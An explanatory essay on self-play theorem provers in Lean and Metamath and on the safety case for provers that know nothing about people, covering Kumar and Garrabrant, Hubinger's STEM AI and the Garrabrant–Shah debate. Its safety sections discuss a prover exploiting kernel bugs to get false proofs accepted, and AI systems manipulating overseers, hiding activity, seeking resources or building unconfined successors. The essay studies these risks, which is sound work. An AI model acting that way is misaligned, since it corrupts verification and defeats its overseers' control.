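# Training theorem provers by self-play in formal environments, without general knowledge of the world

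## What is a prover trained by self-play, and what human input can it do without?

A theorem prover is a computer program that finds proofs of mathematical statements. For a long time, programmers wrote the search rules of such programs by hand. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to guide the search or write the whole proof. One line of this work draws on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A prover has no opponent, but it can practise with a proof assistant, software such as Lean, HOL4 or Metamath that checks every step of a proof written as code. The proof assistant determines whether an attempt succeeded, much as the rules of chess determine who has won, so no human needs to judge. In theorem proving, self-play means that the system trains on experience it generates itself, sometimes including problems it sets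 for itself.

Proof assistants are much older than their use in training provers. Work on Coq, one of the best known, began in 1984. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, explains in Asterisk that mathematicians adopted proof assistants slowly because turning a pen-and-paper proof into code takes a lot of time. He also stresses that a proof assistant checks proofs but doesn't come up with them, which is the prover's job.

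### A short proof in Lean

The chapter Lean's *Tactics*, from the official documentation, works through a very small theorem. Suppose p is true and q is true. Then "p and q and p" is true. In Lean, with some names changed, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem small_example (p q : Prop) (h₁ : p) (h₂ : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h₁
  apply And.intro
  exact h₂
  exact h₁
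```

The first line gives the theorem a name, introduces two propositions p and q, and supplies two assumptions: h₁, a proof of p, and h₂, a proof of q. The claim follows the last single colon, with ∧ standing for "and". Lean then displays a goal, which is a statement still to be proved together with the assumptions available:

```
p q : Prop, h₁ : p, h₂ : q ⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p
```

Every line after the first is a tactic, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The rule And.intro combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The command `apply And.intro` uses this rule backwards, replacing the single goal with two, p and q ∧ p. The command `exact h₁` closes the goal p using the assumption h₁. The second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines close those goals, which completes the proof.

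In Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, a proof state is an ordered list of goals, and a tactic either fails or succeeds with a possibly empty list of new goals. This is close to a board game, with the open goals as the position and the tactics as the moves. A presentation from Lean (2026) makes the same comparison: "Tactics are like game moves". As in chess, a legal move can still lose the game. In an example from the documentation, the goal is 2 + 3 = 5 and the user applies `generalize 3 = x`, which replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean permits the step, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, cannot be proved.

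Few proofs of any interest start from bare logical rules. They draw on a library, the stored definitions and theorems that a prover may use, such as Lean's Mathlib. To show that a + b + c = a + c + b for natural numbers, a user can write one line:

```
rw [Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm b, ← Nat.add_assoc]
```

The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with equations, which here come from two library theorems. Associativity turns a + b + c into a + (b + c), commutativity turns that into a + (c + b), and associativity in reverse gives a + c + b. Both sides now match, so Lean closes the goal.

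Other tactics depend more on the library. The simplifier, `simp`, tries equations that people have tagged as useful for simplification. If a user defines a new operation on lists, proves a fact about it and tags that fact, `simp` can then prove goals that it could not prove before. A newer tactic, `grind`, written by Leonardo de Moura and Kim Morrison, combines several specialised engines, including one for linear arithmetic over the integers and one that splits a problem into cases. One such move may replace a very long chain of elementary steps. So a researcher who gives a prover a set of tactics also gives it a good deal of human mathematical know-how, even if the prover never sees a human proof.

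### Why nobody has to trust the author

Lean's tactics build a proof term, a complete expression in Lean's logical language. For the theorem above, the term is `And.intro h₁ (And.intro h₂ h₁)`. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether a proof is valid, checks this term rather than the tactics. A user can compress the five tactics above into two and get the same term, and the result of the check does not depend on how the term was found. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore leads at worst to a confusing error message, not to a false theorem. The university course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the design as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base". A neural network is part of the untrusted search, as are the tactics and the human mathematician.

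Proof checking in Metamath is about as simple as it can be. Norman Megill created the language, and its specification is about four pages long. A proof lists every step, and each step applies an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker substitutes expressions for the variables and tests whether the result matches. It does no search or inference. Raph Levien wrote a checker in Python and said that its 300 lines, "plus a couple dozen axioms," are the building blocks for all of mathematics. The main collection starts from the axioms of set theory and holds over 40,000 proofs. Metamath's maintainers routinely check it with five programs written by different people in different programming languages.

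This makes it possible to accept a proof of a hard theorem from an unknown program. The reader has to trust only the axioms and a few hundred lines of checking code, and can read the code. The reader does not have to follow the proof or know whether a professor, a crank or a neural network found it, because the check accepts correct proofs and rejects wrong ones regardless of who wrote them.

Readers must still take some things on trust, mainly that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a kernel checks only that the proof proves that statement. Definitions also require some trust. Metamath's checkers treat them as axioms, so a careless definition could introduce a contradiction. According to nLab, a mathematics wiki, users rely on a separate definition checker whose rules are more complicated than plain substitution.

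The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a strict procedure for them. The reader writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool named comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, each of which allowed a malicious program to get a proof of a false statement past the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and according to Lean's release note of 22 July it did not affect comparator. Ramana Kumar found the other, which was worse because it worked even against comparator. According to Lean's note of 28 July, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated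 flaw in an independent checker.

An honest author would be unlikely to hit either bug by accident. The bugs matter more for a system in training, which is rewarded for whatever the kernel accepts and could in principle come across such a bug and keep exploiting it. The usual remedy is to use more checkers and better ones. Lean's Kernel Arena tests about three dozen checkers, some of them variants of each other, on a suite of valid and invalid proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) uses Lean to prove parts of a Lean kernel correct, and this work has already exposed one such bug. With these precautions, the checker is still by far the most reliable judge available to any machine-learning system, and running it takes very little compute.

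### Two ways of making a prover

Developers today usually build a prover by first pretraining a network, which means training it to predict large amounts of existing text or code. They then specialise the resulting language model on formal proofs. Before it attempts its first Lean goal, the model has been trained on textbooks, lecture notes and many arguments between mathematicians, as well as novels, news and advertising.

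The alternative is to learn mainly by interacting with the checker. The network starts out random, which is the strict meaning of "from scratch", and learns everything it knows about proving from the environment. It tries steps, the proof assistant accepts or rejects them, and the few attempts that reach a complete proof become training data for the next round.

A prover can be trained by self-play whether it starts from a pretrained language model or from scratch. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a family of systems in which a prover cooperates with a conjecturer, which proposes new statements for the prover to practise on. Its examples include STP, which starts from pretrained language models, and Minimo, which learns a prover from scratch. Readers therefore can't tell from a phrase like "trained by self-play" what the network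 had learned before self-play began.

Ordinary text has no automatic check comparable to a chess engine, which can show that a move was losing, so developers of language models rely on human raters, who are slow and expensive. Marblestone reports a diagram by the DeepMind researcher David Pfau in which self-play can reach superhuman level but only in closed domains, while imitation of the internet works in open domains but provides no ground truth for improving beyond the data. Mathematics is unusual in permitting both approaches. DeepMind's AlphaProof used a version of the Gemini language model to translate human mathematics into Lean, then trained against Lean's proof checker.

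Two copies of a chess program can supply each other with an endless stream of games at the right level, but a theorem prover has no such opponent to supply its exercises. According to *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) removes the need for human proofs, but somebody must still supply statements to prove, and these must be relevant, varied and neither too easy nor too hard. A chess player also chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a Lean tactic may take any of a library's theorems as its argument. Researchers have filled these gaps with various kinds of human material, and whether a prover can be said to have learned "by itself" depends on which kinds.

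### The five human inputs

People can give a prover five different things.

- Logical rules are the axioms and rules of inference, such as And.intro. No prover can do without these, since they fix what a proof is. Minimo works from this level: it has the axioms of a domain and invents its own practice statements.
- Library and tactics are the stored definitions and theorems, and the commands that apply them. The system in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* needs neither human proofs nor human theorems, but a person writes a general search strategy for it and the network learns to refine that strategy. Such strategies belong here because, like tactics, they build an expert's sense of how to proceed into the available moves.
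- Problem statements are theorems to attempt, without their proofs. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, trained a prover (known as rlCoP) on a large corpus of problems, with practically no hand-made heuristics to guide its search.
- Proofs are human solutions for the network to imitate. Yang and Deng (2019), in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, trained their ASTactic model on a collection of 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 Coq projects.
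- General text is everything else that people write, mathematical or not, and it usually arrives through pretraining. STP has this input because its starting point is a pretrained language model.

A prover that receives one kind of human input on the list does not necessarily receive those below it. Kaliszyk and colleagues supplied problems but no high-level tactics, while the search-strategy system received expert strategies but no problems. A fair description of a prover therefore has to state, for each item on the list, whether humans supplied it.

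The phrase "without human data" can mean that the developers withheld any one of these inputs, or several. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019) reports success in training a prover "without human data", meaning without human proofs. The prover still chose among human-written tactics and drew on a large human-built library, using a standard text-search statistic to help it pick candidate theorems. *TacticZero* (2021) has "from scratch" in its full title, and its network also trained without example proofs, but it chose tactics and their arguments from an existing proof assistant. The researchers sensibly left out human proofs because a theorem may have infinitely many, and the one or two in a library may not be the best to learn from. But these provers had much more human input than AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of the game.

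Withholding an input also does not always remove its influence. The people who built a library knew the proofs and stored lemmas that those proofs needed, so a lemma's presence is a hint that it is useful. The tags that mark equations for `simp` to try are similar hints. A system that has never seen a human proof may therefore still benefit from many of them, and its results don't show how well a prover given only the rules would have done.

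Whether it is worth leaving these inputs out depends on two questions. The first is whether self-play against a checker can produce a strong prover, one that proves theorems people care about and could not easily prove themselves. Marblestone, discussing Peano, a system by Gabriel Poesia at Stanford that doesn't imitate human proofs, says that it has to invent more for itself and may get stuck. The second is whether such a prover would really lack knowledge of people and the physical world. Some AI safety researchers hope it would, because a system without that knowledge should find it harder to deceive or manipulate anyone. General text is the obvious source of knowledge about people, but people also write libraries of formal mathematics, and it is not obvious how much a capable system could infer from one.

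## Why would anyone want a prover that knows nothing about people or the world?

The safety case for a prover that knows nothing about people or the world began as a broader argument about which AI systems are safe to build. Its main source is *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's, and mentions theorem proving only as an example. It defines a human model as a system's internal representation of what people prefer, how they judge things or how they behave. Much safety research at the time tried to give AI systems such models, for instance by training them on human approval. Kumar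 and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without them.

### Reasons for caution

Their first reason concerns audits. Suppose developers want an AGI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They test it on data for an imaginary city, then on some stranger imaginary cities, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should now trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it has a model of humans. A system that knows about transit but not about people will mostly win approval by producing good designs, but one that also knows what people approve of can fit its designs to the reviewers' tastes, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to check the designs with.

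For example, suppose half of a system's designs are good and the reviewers approve every good one. If they also approve one bad design in ten, about 91% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned what reviewers like and they approve nine bad designs in ten, the figure falls to about 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between a system's output and the human audit, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose scores gradually become a worse measure of what the student knows.

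Leaving out the human model doesn't fully solve this. Developers who spot a flawed design will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than that of training, because it acts much less often.

The audit argument has less force for a prover than for a transit planner, because knowledge of psychology can't help a bad proof get past a kernel. It still applies to whatever people judge for themselves, such as whether a formal statement means what they intended. A prover can also exploit a kernel bug without knowing anything about people, so keeping it ignorant of them doesn't protect against such bugs.

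The second reason is that developers might have a correct theory of how to build safe AI and still implement it badly. Kumar and Garrabrant would therefore like every system close to the intended design to be safe too, and they think human models make the nearby designs worse. They describe three ways this could happen.

A system meant for a bounded task might end up pursuing some objective without limit, in which case it seems better for the objective to be abstract, like solving puzzles. As a toy example, if a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, a puzzle solver avoids solving puzzles, while a system that represents human preferences works towards what people least want.

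A faulty system might also do things that its developers would want to stop, such as breaking into computers, hiding its activity or manipulating people. A good psychological model of humans makes all of these much easier, because it helps the system predict what mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant say that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict how people will respond to a message needs only a small change to start choosing messages to produce a particular response.

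If an AGI cares about human values and has poor security, outsiders can gain by threatening those values. A prover that doesn't represent what anyone values is a poor target for such threats.

Two further reasons depend more on the idea that a detailed enough model of a person might itself resemble a person. One is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A system that models humans in detail seems more likely to create such beings by accident. The other is that humans pursue goals, so a system built to predict them may develop subsystems with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the extra risk from this is small.

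They offer no experiment to support these arguments, which they say are not meant to be decisive. For provers, manipulation seems the most important of their concerns. A prover that has never learned of its operators is badly placed to deceive them, even if training goes wrong and gives it aims that nobody intended.

### The difficulties they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant give four reasons why avoiding human models is hard. The most serious one for a prover concerns usefulness. They admit that even if somebody solved a complex task that has nothing to do with people, such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it isn't clear how this would lead to a better future. Giving people a very powerful tool that doesn't encode their values doesn't ensure that those values will prevail.

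Information about people may also reach the prover anyway. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about their designers, and how much this matters in formal mathematics depends on what the training environment contains. It's also hard to specify a task completely. People usually leave out things they care about, which is why researchers hoped that machines would learn to infer the rest. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because its statements specify exactly what counts as success, but somebody still has to translate a real concern into such a statement. Finally, imitating human thought may be the best way to perform well, and information about human preferences may be hard to separate from that thought.

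They conclude that developers should decide early whether human models are a good idea, and then either build them very well or avoid them entirely. To avoid them, they suggest something close to self-play, in which an AI trains in a procedurally generated virtual environment. Such an AI seems much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on human text and video.

### Hubinger's STEM AI

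Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, turned this suggestion into something closer to a plan in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In his STEM AI proposal, developers train a model only on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what happens inside a network, to ensure that the model isn't thinking about anything outside its sandbox. The inspection matters because restricting the training problems only makes the model less likely to learn to model humans, so developers still need to check whether it has worked out more than they intended.

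STEM AI is a broader idea than a prover that knows nothing about people or the world. A model that designs drugs or machines must know a great deal about the physical world and lacks only knowledge of people. A prover that works purely in formal mathematics could do without either kind of knowledge.

Hubinger assessed every proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues it. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

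He thinks STEM AI fails at outer alignment, and that in the limit the best STEM AIs would probably be malign, because some intermediate goals help with almost any task and could put a system at odds with humans. More computing power, for example, would help a prover find more proofs. He adds that STEM AI might still be safe overall if the developers could prevent such behaviour in practice, and that the absence of human models could make this significantly easier.

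Hubinger finds a gap in the sandbox on inner alignment, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. For example, a model might learn to solve engineering problems by searching for good learning algorithms. Even if the developers have checked that model's thoughts, the check doesn't cover what the resulting algorithm will learn when it runs. Hubinger notes that every inner alignment scheme has some version of this problem, but he considers it especially bad here because the safety of STEM AI depends on the sandbox.

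He sees two ways to respond. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve an objective, or they could permit such searches but ensure that each is myopic, meaning that it evaluates an output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. He hopes that either limit would be easier to maintain in a model that doesn't model humans, because modelling an agent such as a person may make a system more agent-like. But he leaves it "somewhat unclear" what the right approach is. The first option looks awkward for a prover, since most of what a prover does is search for ways to reach a goal. Myopia fits better, because a prover could try to prove the goal in front of it without regard to what happens afterwards.

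On training competitiveness, Hubinger points to progress in theorem proving and protein folding but says it remains to be seen how these methods will scale compared with language modelling. Most developers have since started their provers from pretrained language models, which suggests that using human text is at least cheaper.

He sees performance competitiveness as one of the biggest obstacles. A system restricted to STEM problems can't do most of the work that people want from advanced AI. But its work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major illnesses, which might satisfy someone who wants AI mainly for those benefits. The benefits could also give a developer a large enough lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe. A prover restricted to mathematics would capture less of this, because protein folding depends on facts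 about the physical world that can't be derived from the axioms of set theory.

Hubinger's most damaging objection may be that STEM AI does badly if people want their first advanced AI to help align the second. He says it's the only one of the eleven proposals that can't do alignment work at all. Aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about humans, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't. It could even make things worse, by making advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. He suggests focusing on applications that might help indirectly, such as emulating human brains on computers, but doubts this would work. His objection applies most clearly to work that involves human values. Some safety problems may come down to mathematics or to proving that software meets its specification, and a prover might help with those.

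### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021 Garrabrant debated the question with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who thought the approach much less promising. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that it would make AI systems easier to oversee. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a network is reasoning about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a network is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them, so he wanted to prohibit reasoning about people altogether.

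Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them and that systems that do it are harder to oversee, but he was much more optimistic that oversight could work. He also argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who provides the feedback. Humans can train a physics system without teaching it much about people, while a sales system will learn a lot about them however its developers train it.

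Garrabrant replied that the leading safety methods use more human input than a verdict on the answer. In iterated amplification, people answer questions with help from the current AI, and the next version learns to imitate the result. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Both methods expose the AI to human judgements about how to reason. Shah accepted the point and said it had changed his view somewhat. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he made up, while hardly changing the amount in a marketing system.

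A prover that learns by self-play gets its feedback from a proof assistant instead of people, so nobody guides how it reasons. Garrabrant acknowledged this as a risk of his own approach, because a system that has to discover reasoning for itself goes through something like evolution and may end up with alien methods that people struggle to understand. He thought this risk was different in kind from the risk of using human models, and he was unsure which was larger. This was part of his case for studying both approaches, since the one without human models had received much less attention.

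Shah also thought the risk depended on how capable the system was. He considered STEM AI the lower-risk option for systems somewhat smarter than humans, because a system that knows nothing about people can't successfully turn on them. For systems far beyond human ability, he was "way more scared" of it. If such a system has goals, it may seek more resources and so have a reason to investigate the outside world. It could then learn about humans quickly, and nobody would have taught it to care about them. Garrabrant didn't really dispute this, and said that people shouldn't rely on STEM AI forever and that it postpones the problem of getting human values into AI.

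An audience member asked about decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans, and Shah agreed that a developer who followed this approach should probably exclude decision theory. Excluding it is awkward for a mathematical prover, because decision theory and game theory are part of mathematics. A prover with no idea that humans exist could still learn from these fields how rational opponents behave.

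Overall, Shah thought that learning to reason from humans is far easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. He agreed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, showed that AI can sometimes do good science without human models, but he would bet against this for scientific reasoning in general. Considering the whole plan for making the world safe, he thought the route through human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant saw only a small chance of saving the world with systems that don't model people, but he thought it was large enough to deserve attention.

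### Does ignorance necessarily cost performance?

An early reply to the 2019 essay argued that withholding information about what people want limits how useful an AI system can be. A system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the remaining possibilities, so singling out one behaviour among a million takes about 20 bits, and singling out one that serves people well across many situations takes far more. The most useful system is therefore the one that has received and correctly interpreted the most bits about human wishes. But such a system understands people well, which is what the essay warned against.

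The argument is strong for a general assistant and weaker for a prover. A formal statement contains all the information needed to decide whether a proof succeeds, so the prover doesn't have to know why anybody wants the proof. The reply included a possible exception for tools with formal specifications, although it also predicted an upper limit on their usefulness. A prover could therefore be superhuman at proving what people ask for, but people would still have to work out what to ask.

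The same reply made a strategic point that is harder to answer. Avoiding human models helps only if nobody builds the more useful systems in the meantime. That would take very strong global coordination, or a single developer so far ahead that it could use its AI to stop everybody else. In the second case, the AI could not consider how society would react to the plan, so humans would have to do most of the planning.

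For an ignorant prover to be worth building for safety, self-play has to produce a strong prover at a price a cautious developer can pay, and the prover has to stay ignorant as it gets stronger. Its proofs also have to be valuable enough to make a difference before somebody else builds a general system with a full human model. Shah's side needs none of that, but it does need oversight that lets people tell when a system is using its knowledge of them against them, even as systems improve. If Garrabrant is right that nobody can do this reliably, Shah's preferred systems will be more useful but there will be no good way to check them. The way developers build provers today favours Shah on cost, but neither of them had more than a hunch about oversight.

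### Few proposals for provers in particular

Few proposals from 2024 to 2026 would keep a prover ignorant for safety's sake, and the idea appears mostly in informal discussion. In one online exchange, a participant argued that an agent trained only on mathematics need not know that a real world exists, since nobody can deduce the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic. Another answered that people can't secure computers even against other people, and that the agent's developers would have to log in, take measurements and read its proofs, each of which opens a channel to the outside. The second participant also asked what world-saving work a superhuman proof assistant would do. The first conceded that it probably wouldn't do any, and claimed only that a narrow mathematical assistant could reach a higher level of skill at relatively low risk.

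The forum discussion *squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal* has a more specific proposal, which is to train a model to output formal proofs, perhaps starting from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and to add definitions of common concepts. With some adjustment, the model might produce designs for AI systems along with theorems about them. The discussion emphatically warns against running the resulting programs with large amounts of computing power, or even installing software that could run them. Humans should only read them, in the hope of learning something about AI. This guards against Hubinger's worry that a confined model might create an unconfined one, but only if readers follow the warning.

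Better-developed proposals use proof checking without restricting what the AI knows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a framework with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, which checks that an AI system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee comes from the world model and the verifier, and it holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. Knowledge of the world is part of the safety case, because the verifier can't check real-world effects without a world model.

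Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, similarly proposes that instead of deploying a powerful network directly, developers use it to write code together with a formal proof that the code is correct, a practice he calls vericoding. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and his team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. The network's knowledge of people need not be limited, as long as developers run only code whose proof has been checked and the specification is right.

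A third line of work aims for systems that know about the world but have no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Ghosn and fourteen co-authors (2026) present a safety argument for a system that learns from natural-language statements and estimates how probable other statements are. They argue that it could honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. The system would know a lot about people, and its safety would depend on its having no purpose for that knowledge other than prediction.

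### A different reason to drop human data

Researchers also withhold human data because they hope to get a better mathematician. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes agents that start with only the axioms of a formal domain, and its aim is discovery. Human mathematicians choose which conjectures are worth considering, a skill that benchmarks don't test because they set the problems in advance. *TacticZero* also leaves out human proofs in order to make the prover more capable.

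The two motives lead to different choices among the five human inputs. A researcher who wants capability will remove human proofs if they limit the prover, and keep general text if it helps. STP starts from a pretrained model, which is reasonable for that purpose but unsuitable for someone who wants a prover that knows nothing about the world. A researcher who wants safety will remove general text first. Formal proofs by humans are a much smaller concern, because a randomly initialised network trained only on thousands of them might know almost as little about people as one that had never seen a proof.

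## How does AlphaZero's method carry over from board games to proofs?

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo first trained on 30 million positions from expert human games, then improved by playing against itself.

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero started with a random network and the rules of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They also trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24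 hours of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the new method was stronger because it was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained it on chess for nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors to generate 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only about 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

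AlphaZero's designers gave it slightly more than the rules. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, and they used the typical number of legal moves to scale the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. But AlphaZero had no library, example games or text. It didn't need a collection of problems either, because the rules of chess include the starting position.

### The network and the search

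AlphaZero's single neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability. The value estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs a tree search of 800 simulations rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down through the positions explored so far until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then uses that value to update the average for every move along the path, counting from the point of view of the player who made the move.

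At each position s on the way down, the search selects the move a with the highest score:

```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken move a from position s.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gave to move a when it first evaluated s.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken move a from s, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all the moves b available there.
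- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

For example, suppose 16 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, and c is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
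|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The search selects the second move, although the network gave the first the highest prior. Suppose this simulation ends in a bad position with a value of −0.3. The second move's average falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and its visit count rises to 6. The three scores are now 0.32, 0.38 and 0.41, so the next simulation tries the third move, which had the lowest prior. The search tries moves with high priors early, but it keeps returning to them only if the results are good.

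### Training on what the search finds

When the simulations finish, the program chooses a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. Suppose the three moves end with 200, 500 and 100 visits. Their search probabilities, written π, are then 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, while the network's own policy p was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program stores the position along with π. At the end of the game it adds the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

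```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + k‖θ‖²
```

The first term is the error in the network's value v. The second is smallest when the policy matches the search probabilities π. In the example, it falls from 1.17 to 0.90 if the network changes its policy to π. The last term discourages large network weights θ, and the constant k sets how strongly.

This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict the moves the search finds, and the next search starts from these better predictions. Search still helped AlphaGo Zero at the end of training. Silver and colleagues measured the final network at 3,055 Elo when it played the move it rated highest without searching, and at 5,185 when it searched. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

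*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described the same kind of loop and named it expert iteration. The search is a slow expert, and the network is a fast apprentice that learns to imitate it. Each improved network then guides a better search. They tested this on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Training the network on the proportion of search visits to each move, rather than on the chosen move alone, made it about 50 Elo points stronger. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against an unguided one, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero in the same terms, with tree search as the step that improves the policy. In theorem proving, expert iteration means searching for proofs,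 training on those found and searching again.

### A proof as a series of moves

To use this method on proofs, a researcher has to specify states, actions and a reward. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, do this for a very small system, with three axioms and one rule of inference:

```
Ax1:  A → (B → A)
Ax2:  (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
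Ax3:  (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)
```

The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and each letter can stand for any formula. The rule, modus ponens, allows one to conclude Y from X and X → Y.

The state is a stack of formulas, which starts empty. Three of the agent's four possible actions put an axiom on top of the stack. The fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. If the top one has the form X → Y and the one below it is X, the agent replaces both with Y. The agent succeeds when the target is the only formula on the stack.

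The statement A → A is obvious but isn't one of the axioms. The agent can prove it in five actions:

| Step | Action | Stack, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ax1 | A → (B → A) |
| 2 | Ax1 | A → (B → A); A → (C → A) |
| 3 | Ax2 | A → (B → A); A → (C → A); (A → (C → A)) → ((A → C) → (A → A)) |
| 4 | Modus ponens | A → (B → A); (A → C) → (A → A) |
| 5 | Modus ponens | A → A |

The table shows Ax2 with its letters already filled in, but the program works out the substitution itself when it applies modus ponens. In the last step it sets C to B → A, which turns A → C into the formula at the bottom of the stack.

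With four actions available at each step, there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five actions. Only 54 use three axioms and two applications of modus ponens in an order that can leave one formula on the stack. A computer can try all of these in an instant, so it doesn't need a neural network to find this proof. But a 20-step proof is one of up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) sequences, and a useful policy lets the search skip most of them.

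Ota and colleagues use no explicit reward, such as 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, the actions so far are a proof of that formula, so the agent can learn from them even if it was trying to prove something else.

Their agent works forwards from the axioms. Most provers that use a proof assistant instead work backwards from the theorem. For these provers, the state is the set of open goals, an action is a tactic, and the prover is rewarded when no goals remain. The value estimates how likely the prover is to close a goal, rather than how likely a player is to win.

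### How proving differs from a board game

A prover has no opponent, so it lacks both the exercises and the early feedback that AlphaZero gets from self-play. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes self-play between two players as generating its own curriculum, a series of tasks that get gradually harder. Self-play also gives feedback from the start, because even two players who move at random finish the game, so the network has wins and losses to learn from.

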